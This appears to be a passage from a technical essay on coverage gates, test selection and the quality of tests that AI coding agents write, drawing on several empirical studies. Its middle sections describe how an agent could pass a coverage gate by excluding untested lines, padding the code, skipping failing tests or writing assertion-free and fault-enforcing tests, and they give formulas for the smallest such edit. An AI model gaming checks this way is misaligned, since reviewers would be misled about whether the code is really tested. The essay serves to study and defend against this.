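The last two rows show the effect most clearly. After selecting the affected tests, FastCI looks for redundant ones. It treats two tests as equivalent for a changed function if the chain of calls around that function is the same up to three steps in either direction and the tests have the same task type and hardware requirements. It keeps the cheapest test in each group and drops the rest. This lowered the GPU cost from 39.4% to 28.6% of a full run. The share of affected tests that FastCI kept fell by 18.3 percentage points, while coverage fell by 0.6.

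Qiao and colleagues argue that the pruned tests would have added little, since each executes the changed function in the same context as a test that FastCI keeps. ByteDance now uses FastCI for its normal CI runs, where it has cut the average time by 58.4%. In 784 runs over three weeks, nobody reported a regression caused by an omitted test.

Three weeks without a reported problem is reassuring but not strong evidence. Even if somebody would have noticed every such regression, zero in 784 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4% (at 95% confidence), or roughly one a week at that volume. The table measures which tests reached the changed code, not how many faults the selections would have caught. Two tests with the same chain of calls can also pass different values to the function, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that tests covering the same lines can differ in their inputs and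 assertions.

The shop's discount function shows why inputs matter. `test_quarter` and `test_half` both call `price_to_pay` directly, and `test_half` executes every line that `test_quarter` does, so removing `test_quarter` leaves coverage at 90%. But only `test_quarter` kills mutant 5, which adds the discount rate to the order total instead of multiplying the two. On the 200-dollar order in `test_half`, the 40-dollar cap on discounts hides the mistake. On an 80-dollar order, the customer would get 40 dollars off instead of 20. In simulations with real bugs, Chen and colleagues found a similar loss when they removed tests that looked redundant by coverage.

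Tools can also select tests for coverage from the start. The Codecov service collects coverage reports and displays the results on pull requests. Its *Label Analysis for Automated Test Selection* describes a feature that picks a subset of tests to cover the difference between two commits. Taken literally, that aim is weaker than safety, because one test may be enough to cover the changed lines even though ten others depend on them.

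### Coverage from tests that did not run

Coverage services offer to fill in missing results with older ones, so that a team's overall coverage doesn't drop sharply each time it skips tests for good reason.

Codecov's *Carryforward Flags* describes how to reuse earlier coverage reports when a project skips some of its tests. The project labels each report with a "flag", such as `ui` for the user interface tests. If a commit has no report for a flag, Codecov can use the one from an earlier commit. If the project has not turned this option on, the files under that flag count as 0% covered.

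Suppose the shop has 600 countable lines of server code and 400 of website code. In the last full run, the tests executed 500 of the server lines and 310 of the website lines, or 81% overall. An agent then renames a field in the data the server sends to the website. The agent updates the server tests, and CI runs only the server tests because no website file has changed.

| | Server | Website | Total |
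|---|---|---|---|
| Last full run | 500 of 600 | 310 of 400 | 81% |
| New commit, no carryforward | 500 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 50% |
| New commit, with carryforward | 500 of 600 | 310 of 400, from the old report | 81% |

If a website test would have failed because the old field no longer exists, the selection has missed a real regression. Without carryforward, an 80% threshold would still have blocked the pull request for low coverage. Carryforward adds the 310 lines that the website's tests covered in an earlier run, so the pull request passes the gate. The rule also requires the tests to pass, but the website's tests did not run on this change.

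Carrying coverage forward is reasonable if the selection is safe, because a test that the change cannot affect would execute the same lines and give the same result. If the selection is unsafe, carryforward hides the drop in coverage that might have prompted someone to investigate.

Other services work similarly. Datadog's *Code Coverage Carryforward* describes a feature that searches a commit's ancestors for the most recent report for each missing flag and merges it with the new reports. The feature is still in preview, and Datadog recommends that teams start with a gate that doesn't block merges while they observe its effects. Coveralls' *Better monorepo support* describes a service that carries forward the last report of each subproject in a large repository that did not run, then calculates total coverage as usual.

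Some tools fill in the missing coverage from skipped tests, test by test. According to Codecov's *Getting Started with Automated Test Selection*, its test selection requires a carryforward mode called "labels", where a label is the name of a test. Datadog's selection tool adds the coverage of skipped tests back into the total for Java, .NET, Go and JavaScript, but not for Python, Ruby or Swift. Skipping a test may therefore lower the reported coverage of a Python project but not a Java project.

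By default, Codecov's pull request comments omit flags with carried-forward coverage, so reviewers may not notice that some results are old. A team can turn on a column that shows which ones are.

### Changing the fraction

A project can raise coverage without testing more of its existing code by excluding untested lines or by adding lines that run automatically. For example, a project might have 1,000 countable lines, of which the tests execute 760, and a gate that requires 80%.

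| Edit | Lines executed ÷ lines counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 760 ÷ 1,000 | 76.0% |
| Write tests that reach 40 more lines | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80.0% |
| Exclude 60 lines that no test runs | 760 ÷ 940 | 80.9% |
| Add 200 lines that run automatically | 960 ÷ 1,200 | 80.0% |

For a project with *n* countable lines, *c* of them executed, and a threshold *t*, the smallest edit of each kind is:

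*lines to reach with new tests = tn − c*

*untested lines to exclude = n − c/t*

*automatically executed lines to add = (tn − c) ÷ (1 − t)*

Suppose tests cover 760 of a project's 1,000 lines and the gate requires 80% coverage. An agent can pass the gate by testing 40 more lines, excluding 50 untested lines from the count, or adding 200 lines of covered padding. With a threshold of 90%, those numbers rise to 140, 156 and 1,400. The stricter threshold makes padding impractical, but the agent still needs to exclude only slightly more lines than it would have to test, and excluding them takes much less work.

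Padding can be accidental. Python executes the top-level statements of a file when another file first imports it. If a developer adds a file with 200 lines of constants, such as delivery prices for 200 regions, one test that imports the file will cover all 200 lines, even if it checks none of the prices. Diff coverage for that pull request is 100%, and the project passes the gate with the same 240 untested lines as before.

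Once a project has excluded a function from coverage, an agent could rewrite all of it in a later pull request without adding any lines that the gate measures.

Teams still have good reasons to exclude some code. One Apache project's settings file excludes build output and code generated from data format descriptions. Developers don't normally edit such code by hand, and they usually have to fix any faults in the generator. Teams may also exclude code that can't run on the CI machine, such as code for a different operating system.

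The Apache project also excludes its test files, which can make the gate stricter because running the tests executes nearly all the lines in those files. Counting 500 lines of test code would raise the example project's coverage from 76% to 84% (1,260 of 1,500 lines), and it would pass. A reviewer therefore has to look at which lines an exclusion removes to judge whether it is suspicious.

Skip markers change coverage by controlling which tests run. In the Python testing tool pytest, a marker such as `@pytest.mark.skip` above a test prevents it from running. Pytest then reports the test as skipped, which does not make the suite fail. This is useful when a test needs special hardware or a service that is temporarily unavailable, but an agent can also skip a test because it fails. In the discount example, skipping `test_half` lowers coverage from 90% to 80%, which is still enough to pass. The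 mutation score falls from 80% to 60%, because no other test checks the cap on discounts.

Teams sometimes have good reason to relax the threshold itself. Suppose the tests execute 800 of a project's 1,000 lines, and a developer merges two copies of a well-tested function, which removes 40 executed lines. Coverage falls from 80% to 79.2% (760 of 960 lines), although the code is simpler and still has 200 untested lines. The Apache project allows overall coverage to fall by 1% for reasons like this. It also reports diff coverage for information only, because the default settings would block harmless restructuring.

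Losses within this kind of tolerance can add up, because the check compares each pull request with the coverage the previous one left. Ten pull requests that each lower coverage by 0.9 points would take a project from 80% to 71% without failing the check. A fixed minimum prevents this, as long as nobody lowers it to match the reduced coverage.

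## Generated tests that run code without checking it

An agent can also satisfy a coverage gate as intended, by writing tests that run the uncovered lines. The number of faults those tests detect depends on their assertions, which the usual test-generation procedure barely checks.

### The generation loop

Tools that raise coverage automatically usually work in a loop:

1. Find production code that no test runs.
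2. Have a language model write a test that should reach it.
3. Run the test.
4. Keep the test if it passes and coverage rises. Otherwise, discard it or try again.

Meta built TestGen-LLM, an early industrial example, in 2023 to add tests to Instagram and Facebook's Android code. The tool gave language models an existing test file, with or without the code under test, and asked for tests of cases the file missed. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the filters that each new test then had to pass.

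| Filter | What it rejects | Does it examine the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| The test builds | Code that does not compile | No |
| The test passes | Any failing test | Only by rejecting assertions that the current code does not satisfy |
| The test passes five times out of five | Flaky tests | No |
| Coverage rises | Tests that run no new code | No |

Alshahwan and colleagues discarded generated tests that failed. A failing test might have found a real bug, but a wrong assertion was more likely, and their tool could not automatically tell the two apart. Discarding failures favors tests with no assertions, because they are less likely to fail than tests that check for a specific result.

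In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. The coverage filter removed more than half of the tests that passed. Some of those were probably duplicates, since in an early trial the tool proposed four tests that differed only superficially. But the filter also removes tests that check covered lines with new values. If the shop already tests delivery fees for orders of 80 and 20 dollars, the loop would discard the assertion `delivery_fee(50) == 0` because it adds no coverage, even though it is the only one of the three that would fail if `>=` became `>`.

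A weak test can also prevent the loop from accepting a better one. Suppose the loop accepts a test that calls `price_to_pay(80, "OLD")` and asserts nothing. The line `return None` now counts as covered. If a later run generates a test with the same call and an assertion that the result is `None`, coverage does not rise and the loop discards the new test.

Meta's use of TestGen-LLM had two safeguards that a coding agent's pull request may lack. The tool only added tests, leaving existing ones unchanged, and engineers reviewed each proposal separately. The engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations during Meta events held to improve tests.

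### Five weak tests with full coverage

Suppose the shop emails a receipt after each order.

```python
def send_receipt(mailer, address, total, code):
    price = price_to_pay(total, code)
    text = f"You paid {price:.2f} dollars"
    mailer.send(address, text)
    return text
```

Each of the following tests runs every line of `send_receipt`. They use `Mock()` from Python's standard library so that no real email goes out.

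**No assertion.** The test fails only if something crashes.

```python
def test_receipt_runs():
    send_receipt(Mock(), "ana@example.com", 80, "QUARTER")
```

**Existence check only.** Any text will do, including a receipt for the wrong amount.

```python
def test_receipt_exists():
    text = send_receipt(Mock(), "ana@example.com", 80, "QUARTER")
    assert text is not None
```

**Mock verification only.** The test checks that the function sent one email, but not what the email said or who received it.

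```python
def test_receipt_sent():
    mailer = Mock()
    send_receipt(mailer, "ana@example.com", 80, "QUARTER")
    mailer.send.assert_called_once()
```

A test that relies only on a snapshot compares the function's output with a copy saved from an earlier run. It detects changes, but the saved copy may never have been checked for correctness, and a single command can usually replace it.

```python
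def test_receipt_snapshot(snapshot):
    text = send_receipt(Mock(), "ana@example.com", 80, "QUARTER")
    assert text == snapshot
```

Going by its name, the test checks the discount, but it replaces the code under test with a mock, so the 60 comes from the test itself.

```python
def test_receipt_discount():
    with patch("shop.price_to_pay", return_value=60):
        text = send_receipt(Mock(), "ana@example.com", 80, "QUARTER")
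    assert text == "You paid 60.00 dollars"
```

The next table shows which of three later faults each test would catch.

| Test | Discount added instead of subtracted | Email never sent | Function returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Existence check | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mock verification | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Snapshot | Caught | Missed | Caught |
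| Mocked discount | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Asserts the text and the email's contents | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Mocking the discount function would be reasonable if other tests checked it properly. Of these five weaknesses, it is the only one coverage can reveal, because the other four tests run the real function. If a pull request changed `price_to_pay` and this were its only test, diff coverage would be 0%.

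### How often agents write weak tests

Banik and colleagues looked for weak tests in 33,596 pull requests by five agents, across 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. For each test file in a pull request, they searched the lines the agent had added for common kinds of assertion. They sorted the resulting 86,156 patches into eight categories.

| What the added lines contain | Rating |
|---|---|
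| No assertion | Weak |
| Only checks that something exists | Weak |
| Only true-or-false checks | Weak |
| Only checks on how the code used a mock | Weak |
| Only snapshot comparisons | Weak |
| A comparison with a value | Strong |
| A check for an error, a type or an item in a collection | Strong |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong |

The weak categories account for 80.2% of the patches. Counting mocks and snapshots as strong would change that total by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the weak patches contain either no assertions, only existence checks, or only true-or-false checks.

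The 80.2% overstates the problem because most test files contain more than the lines an agent adds. Suppose an agent updates a call in an existing test:

```diff
-    price = price_to_pay(80, "QUARTER")
+    price = price_to_pay(total=80, code="QUARTER")
     assert price == 60
```

The test is as strong as before, but the only added line has no assertion, so the patch counts as weak.

New files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. Among these, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures may still be somewhat low, because the search covers any source file in a test folder, which can include support code not meant to assert anything, and it can miss a project's own assertion functions. The search chose the same category as the human reviewers for 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches.

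The ratings can also be too high. The receipt test with the mocked discount would count as strong because it compares the text with a specific value.

Strong checks also seem to depend on the type of task. They appeared in 18.2% of patches for new features and 25.6% of patches for bug fixes. Agents may write better assertions when the request is about a specific behaviour, but Banik and colleagues could not see the prompts.

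These figures describe agents from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests. Later models appear to write better tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) compared tests that different generations of Claude wrote for Quay, Red Hat's software for storing container images. Of the 233 tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 10.3% had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7% of the 214 tests by later models. The project's instructions to the agents may also have changed over that time, but a gap this large is a good reason not to apply the 2024–2025 figures to current agents.

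### Whether agents overuse mocks

Mocks make it easier to write a test that passes, because the test's author decides what the dependency returns. Hora and Robbes found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. They detected mocks by searching the code for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". This method was correct for 94 of 100 manually checked commits.

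Part of the gap reflects which projects use agents. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes consider negligible.

Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference between agents' and humans' use of mocks in Java. They estimated that agents' new tests were slightly less likely to create a mock than human tests of the same length in the same project, but the uncertainty allowed for a difference in either direction. They counted mocks created in each test's own body, while Hora and Robbes counted commits that added mocks in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A commit with more or longer tests has more chances to include a mock, so agents could add mocks in more commits without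 using them more often per test.

Neither count shows whether the mocks were a mistake. One commit that Hora and Robbes use to illustrate their method adds a test to the machine-learning project MLflow. The test replaces an evaluation function with a mock and checks only that the program called it once. The test is meant to show that users can leave out a certain input, and even this limited check is fair evidence of that.

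### Whether agents' tests reach their own code

Some generated tests don't even run the code they accompany. Dipongkor and colleagues measured how much agents' tests add to diff coverage in merged pull requests that changed both production code and tests:

1. Run the project's entire test suite on the final version of the pull request and record diff coverage.
2. Undo the pull request's changes to test files, but keep its production code.
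3. Run the suite again.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Average gain, before rounding | 15.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Pull requests with any gain | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

Most of the gain came from pull requests that added features. In Java, 14 of the 17 feature pull requests gained coverage, and the average rose from 39.7% to 87.0%. Bug fixes gained an average of 5.0 points in Java and 6.6 in Python.

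A pull request that doesn't raise coverage of the changed lines may still have good tests. In Java, the existing tests often ran all of those lines already, so coverage could not rise even if a new test added a useful assertion. This explanation works less well for Python, where only 8% already had full coverage. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain added new tests, and Dipongkor and colleagues don't identify why coverage did not rise. One possibility is that the tests replaced the changed functions with mocks and so never ran them.

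The paper's most alarming figure is that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, but it covers only Java pull requests that showed no coverage gain and still had uncovered lines. At most two dozen pull requests meet those conditions, so one large clean-up could account for much of the total. The selection also favours deletions because it excludes pull requests in which new tests raised coverage. Some deletions are necessary because the code under test no longer exists.

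Error handling had some of the lowest coverage. Even with the agents' tests, 81.0% of the new Python lines that Dipongkor and colleagues classed as catching errors were not run by any test. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but it was based on only 43 lines.

The samples are fairly narrow. Only 10 Java and 34 Python projects could be built and measured, and the Java projects were smaller than average.

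### How agents' tests compare with human tests

Banik and colleagues studied only agents, so their results don't show whether agents write weak tests more often than people do.

Milanese and colleagues compared agent-supported and human pull requests within the same Java projects. Of the 130,067 test methods added by agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% had no explicit oracle, compared with 10.6% of the 266,954 human test methods. After adjusting for the project and the length of the test, the odds that a test had an oracle were 1.71 times as high for agents. Tests that contained assertions had about 2.4 assertions on average in both groups.

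This comparison may understate how much human tests check. Developers sometimes put assertions in a separate helper function, and Milanese and colleagues did not count those assertions as part of the test's own oracle. Human tests called helpers somewhat more often (24.8% compared with 20.6%), so this may explain some of the gap.

Agents also deleted tests less often than people did. In a typical project, 4.6% of agent-supported pull requests that changed only tests deleted a test, compared with 8.1% of human ones. The difference was smaller for tests connected to a change in production code (3.7% compared with 4.6%). This contrasts with the 82 deletions in the other Java data, but Milanese and colleagues compared agents with people across many more projects and did not select pull requests by how their coverage changed.

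When agents edited an existing test, they added or rewrote an assertion more often than people did (23.5% compared with 19.6% in a typical project). Edits rarely removed a test's explicit oracle altogether. This happened in 458 (0.79%) of the tests modified by agent-supported pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified by human ones. The removals were concentrated in a few projects, and in seven of them agents were clearly more likely than people to remove the oracle. Some of these edits may have moved the assertions into helpers.

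Coverage was similar for agents and people in pull requests that changed both tests and production code. The test suite ran 51.3% of the new production lines from agents and 48.1% of those from people, a difference that could easily be chance. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they exercised, compared with 55.6% for human tests, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

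*Testing with AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of 2,232 commits, also found that AI-written tests had more assertions relative to the length of the code and produced similar gains in coverage. It recommends mutation testing to find out whether the extra assertions detect more faults.

### Testing the tests with faults

Leith did measure fault detection, in a study mainly of Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Extractor over several weeks under Leith's direction. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, Leith had not directly asked it to. Leith compared a sample of these tests with human-written ones from two mature Python projects, the web framework Django and the data library Pandas.

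In the first experiment, Leith restored the production code to its state before the commit that introduced each test, then ran the test again. A useful test should fail, because the fix or feature it checks is gone. Leith then planted small faults in the lines that the test's commit had changed and in the wider code that the test runs. Finally, AI reviewers graded the design of each test, and a person checked every flaw the reviewers rated critical.

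| | Extractor (Claude) | Django (human) | Pandas (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail on the earlier code | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in lines the commit changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a moderate flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

The percentages of mutants killed are for individual tests, so other tests in the same suite may catch the rest.

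The first row is weaker evidence than the mutation results because a test with no assertions can count as effective. If a commit introduces a new function, reverting to the earlier code removes it, and any test that calls the function will crash. The reviewers found seven Extractor tests with weak assertions, and all seven proved defective. Five of them had passed the first-row experiment, three because the function they tested was new. In the mutation experiment, by contrast, the functions are still there when the test runs.

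One of the defective tests shows how an exact assertion can be useless. The function it tests looks up a file by its full path and, if that fails, by part of its name. The test is meant to prove that the full path takes priority, but its sample data contains only one file, so both methods return the same answer. A search for assertions would have rated the test as strong, but it still passed when Leith disabled the full-path lookup.

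Leith's title says that Claude's tests are "not weaker", which here means the data rule out large gaps. For example, Extractor's rate of critical flaws is unlikely to be more than 3.2 percentage points above that of Pandas. But the Pandas rate was only 0.3%, so Extractor's could still be several times higher. The mutation results support the claim better, especially for the lines each commit changed.

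Extractor is one project by one developer and may not be typical, so Leith also examined tests by recent Claude models in Quay and in AWX, a tool for automating IT work. Individual tests killed 44.8% of the mutants in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, close to or above the rates in the human projects. Critical flaws were slightly more common, at 3.7% and 2.9%. These results cover only Python and Claude, and Leith does not claim that they apply to other languages or models.

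### Why the studies disagree

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, rated 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of those written by humans. This is compatible with the finding that 80.2% of agents' patches are weak, because that figure includes patches with no assertions. Tests without assertions don't lower the share of assertions rated strong.

The analysis by Jhanglani and colleagues also left out most of the files. Their tool recognised assertions written as function calls, such as `self.assertEqual(price, 60)`, but could not properly handle the plain `assert` statements that pytest users write. It found assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human test files and 29,353 of 179,732 agent files, which they acknowledge invalidates a direct comparison. The tool also found no negative numbers in either group's tests, probably because it looked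 for −1 as a single value, while Python's parser represents it as a minus sign applied to 1.

Jhanglani and colleagues analysed each whole test file that a pull request touched. If an agent edits one line of a file with 50 human-written assertions, all 50 count as the agent's. This makes the two groups look more alike.

The next table applies the rules from three of the studies to the same edits, even though Milanese and colleagues studied only Java.

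| Edit by an agent | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues | Jhanglani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test with no assertion | Weak | No oracle | Not counted |
| New test with `self.assertIsNotNone(text)` | Weak | Has an oracle | Weak |
| New test with `self.assertIsInstance(text, str)` | Strong | Has an oracle | Weak |
| New test with `assert price == 60` | Strong | Has an oracle | Not rated |
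| Renamed argument in an old test, same assertion | Weak | Oracle kept | Rates every recognised assertion in the file |

The studies also cover different pull requests. Milanese and colleagues included only merged ones, so reviewers could reject or improve weak tests first, while Banik and colleagues included unmerged ones. The agents also differ in age. 40% of the agent-supported pull requests that Milanese and colleagues studied date from March and April 2026.

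The comparisons give little reason to think that recent agents write weaker tests than people on average. The best evidence is the mutation testing of Claude's Python tests and the comparison within Java projects, although the Java study did not measure fault detection. The 80.2% figure is better evidence that many test changes add no strong check.

Weak tests are also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. Milanese and colleagues found that differences between projects and between pull requests accounted for 84% of the variation in whether a new test had an oracle. Tests without oracles therefore tend to arrive together, and a pull request full of them can pass the gate even if the agent's tests are usually good.

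## Generated tests that lock in existing faults

Even an exact assertion won't catch a fault if it expects the wrong result, which can happen when a model works out the expected value from the faulty code.

### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The code shows what a program does, which may not be what its developers intended. Traditional test generators such as EvoSuite, a tool for Java, record the current version's results as correct. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) point out in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* that this limits the tools' ability to detect existing faults. Language models might do better because they can also use names, comments and what they learned from similar programs.

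Suppose the online shop promises 10% off any order of five or more items, but an agent writes `>` instead of `>=`.

```python
def bulk_discount(items):
    if items > 5:
        return 10
    return 0
```

A model that sees only this function could easily write the following test.

```python
def test_bulk_discount():
    assert bulk_discount(4) == 0
    assert bulk_discount(5) == 0
    assert bulk_discount(6) == 10
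```

The test reaches every line and both branch destinations, and each assertion compares the result with an exact value. But the second assertion is wrong, because the shop owes a customer with five items a 10% discount. As in the delivery example, mutation testing does not reveal the mistake:

| Version | 4 items | 5 items | 6 items | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as written | 0 | 0 | 10 | Passes |
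| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 10 | 10 | Fails |
| `>` becomes `<` | 10 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| `5` becomes `6` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| `return 10` becomes `return 11` | 0 | 0 | 11 | Fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 1 | 10 | Fails |

The test kills all five mutants, so the mutation score is 100%. But the mutant with `>=` is the correct program. Without the wrong assertion, that mutant would survive and the score would be 80%, so an agent trying to kill surviving mutants would have a reason to add the wrong assertion.

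In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call a test *fault-enforcing* if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. When someone corrects the code, the test fails as it would for a real regression, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. An agent told only to make the tests pass could put the fault back.

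### How closely models follow the code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether assertions were correct, using code from 24 Java projects. They gave each model the same correct assertions twice, once with the correct code and once with a faulty version. The table shows the share of correct assertions that each model accepted when given the whole class and its documentation. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini in a later replication.

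| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate but also had the largest drop, 27 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not stop it from relying on the code. Descriptive names helped more. A test name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes the expected behavior, regardless of what the code does. Replacing the test and variable names in developers' tests with names like `test0` and `var0` reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%.

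Agents often test code they have just written. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found that models are misled less by their own faulty code than by faulty code from elsewhere. Seeing faulty instead of correct code lowered the share of correct tests by an average of 8.5 points for the model's own code and 17.1 points for other code.

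Models can also write tests that assert the correct result when the code produces a wrong one. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) changed the behaviour of short Java and Python programs, usually by editing one line, and asked eight models to write tests for the new versions. One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edit made it skip the last one. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected result of 10, although the edited program printed 9.

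Of the 119,163 tests for edited programs, 23,977 failed, and over 99% of those passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues treat these failures as model errors because they treated each edit as a new requirement. If the edits had been faults, about a fifth of the tests would have detected them, but a generator that keeps only passing tests would have discarded those tests. The programs came from a public dataset that may have been in the models' training data, and the researchers kept only programs for which all of a model's original tests passed. Both conditions make it easier for a model to generate tests that match the original behaviour.

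### Faults injected into 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce faults in real projects. They used 50 merged pull requests from the scientific computing library SciPy, 50 from IBM's quantum computing framework Qiskit and 45 from the data library pandas. All of them contained changed lines that the existing tests did not fully cover, which is where a diff coverage gate would ask for more tests. The experiment had five steps:

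1. Treat the merged code as correct and create mutants of the functions that the pull request changed, along with other methods in the same classes. This produced 60,780 mutants.
2. Discard every mutant that the project's own tests catch.
3. Show a model the correct and faulty versions of each remaining function, and keep the mutant only if the model can write a test that tells them apart within eight attempts.
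4. Give Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code and the difference between them. The model writes a test for the changed lines and revises it for up to six turns, until it passes and covers them.
5. Run the test on the faulty code and on the correct code, which the model never saw in step 4.

The two results place each test in one of four classes.

| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
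|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The rates are uncertain because they vary widely between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share is 8.4% to 26.2%. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

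Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the code to raise an error. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser. Calling the function with its default settings therefore crashed, and the generated test asserted that it should crash.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how long these tests would keep enforcing their faults by putting each fault into later versions of the project and rerunning its test. They did this for 2,480 fault-test pairs, over up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, came to detect their fault instead.

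Faults also accumulated in a separate simulation, in which the researchers moved through a project's history and added one fault and its fault-enforcing test at each pull request where a suitable pair was available. By the end, the code contained an average of 10 to 13 faults, and generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them. The developers' own tests caught 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas.

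### How the design affects these figures

The fault-enforcing share of 8% to 17% applies to pull requests that contain a fault the existing tests miss. If one in ten pull requests contained such a fault, and nothing else changed, the share across all pull requests would be around 1% to 2%.

Discarding the mutants that existing tests caught makes the developers' tests look weaker than they are. Those tests had already caught 58.6% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. The 14% to 30% covers only faults that they had originally missed, and it is a minimum because it counts a fault only if a developer's test fails with that fault alone. If the unclear cases are included, the tests could have caught up to 57% in SciPy, 34% in Qiskit and 41% in pandas.

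The third step removes mutants that behave like the original program, along with faults the model could not detect. No test could enforce or reveal a mutant that behaves like the original, so removing these mutants raises both the fault-enforcing and fault-revealing shares. The fault-revealing share may also be too high because many of the fault-revealing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues inspected had caught obvious faults that a developer would be unlikely to make. It is harder to say whether models would enforce realistic faults more or less often than mutants.

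Telling the model to revise its test until it passes on the faulty code increases the fault-enforcing share and reduces the fault-revealing share, because the model also revises tests that correctly fail. The researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns, which an ordinary generator would discard. Discarding them removes every fault-revealing test from the data and raises the fault-enforcing share of the remaining tests to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. The experiment had no comparison group in which the model was free to leave a test failing, so it cannot separate the effect of the instruction to revise from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct.

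Nobody reviewed the tests, so the figures are higher than they would be in a project with careful reviewers. A SciPy maintainer would probably question a test that expects a function to crash with its default settings. A wrong number in a long list of expected values would be easier to miss.

The persistence figures also don't account for people noticing the faults. The researchers put each fault back into every later version, so no user could report it and no developer could fix it. This makes the result less surprising, since a test will usually keep passing if nobody edits it or the function it tests. Later versions of the developers' tests would have exposed 36.3% of the faults in SciPy at some point, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

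Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. A stronger model might recognise more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

### Expected results from outside the code

The model can get the code's intended behavior from a requirement, a bug report or documentation. If it had read "10% off orders of five or more items", it could have written `bulk_discount(5) == 10` without reading the function.

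In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested five models on short Python tasks. They collected faulty solutions that models had written from the task descriptions and chose the hardest fault for each task. They then asked the five models to write tests. The tests counted as detecting a fault if they failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

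Tests that models wrote from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14%. Coverage barely differed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 97.3% from the description alone and 97.4% in the shared conversation. A coverage gate could not have separated the two sets of tests, which is consistent with the earlier finding that coverage is a weak indicator of fault detection when the code is already faulty.

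When the model was given both the description and the code, fault detection was 13.2 percentage points lower than with the description alone and only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better on their own than a full description with the code.

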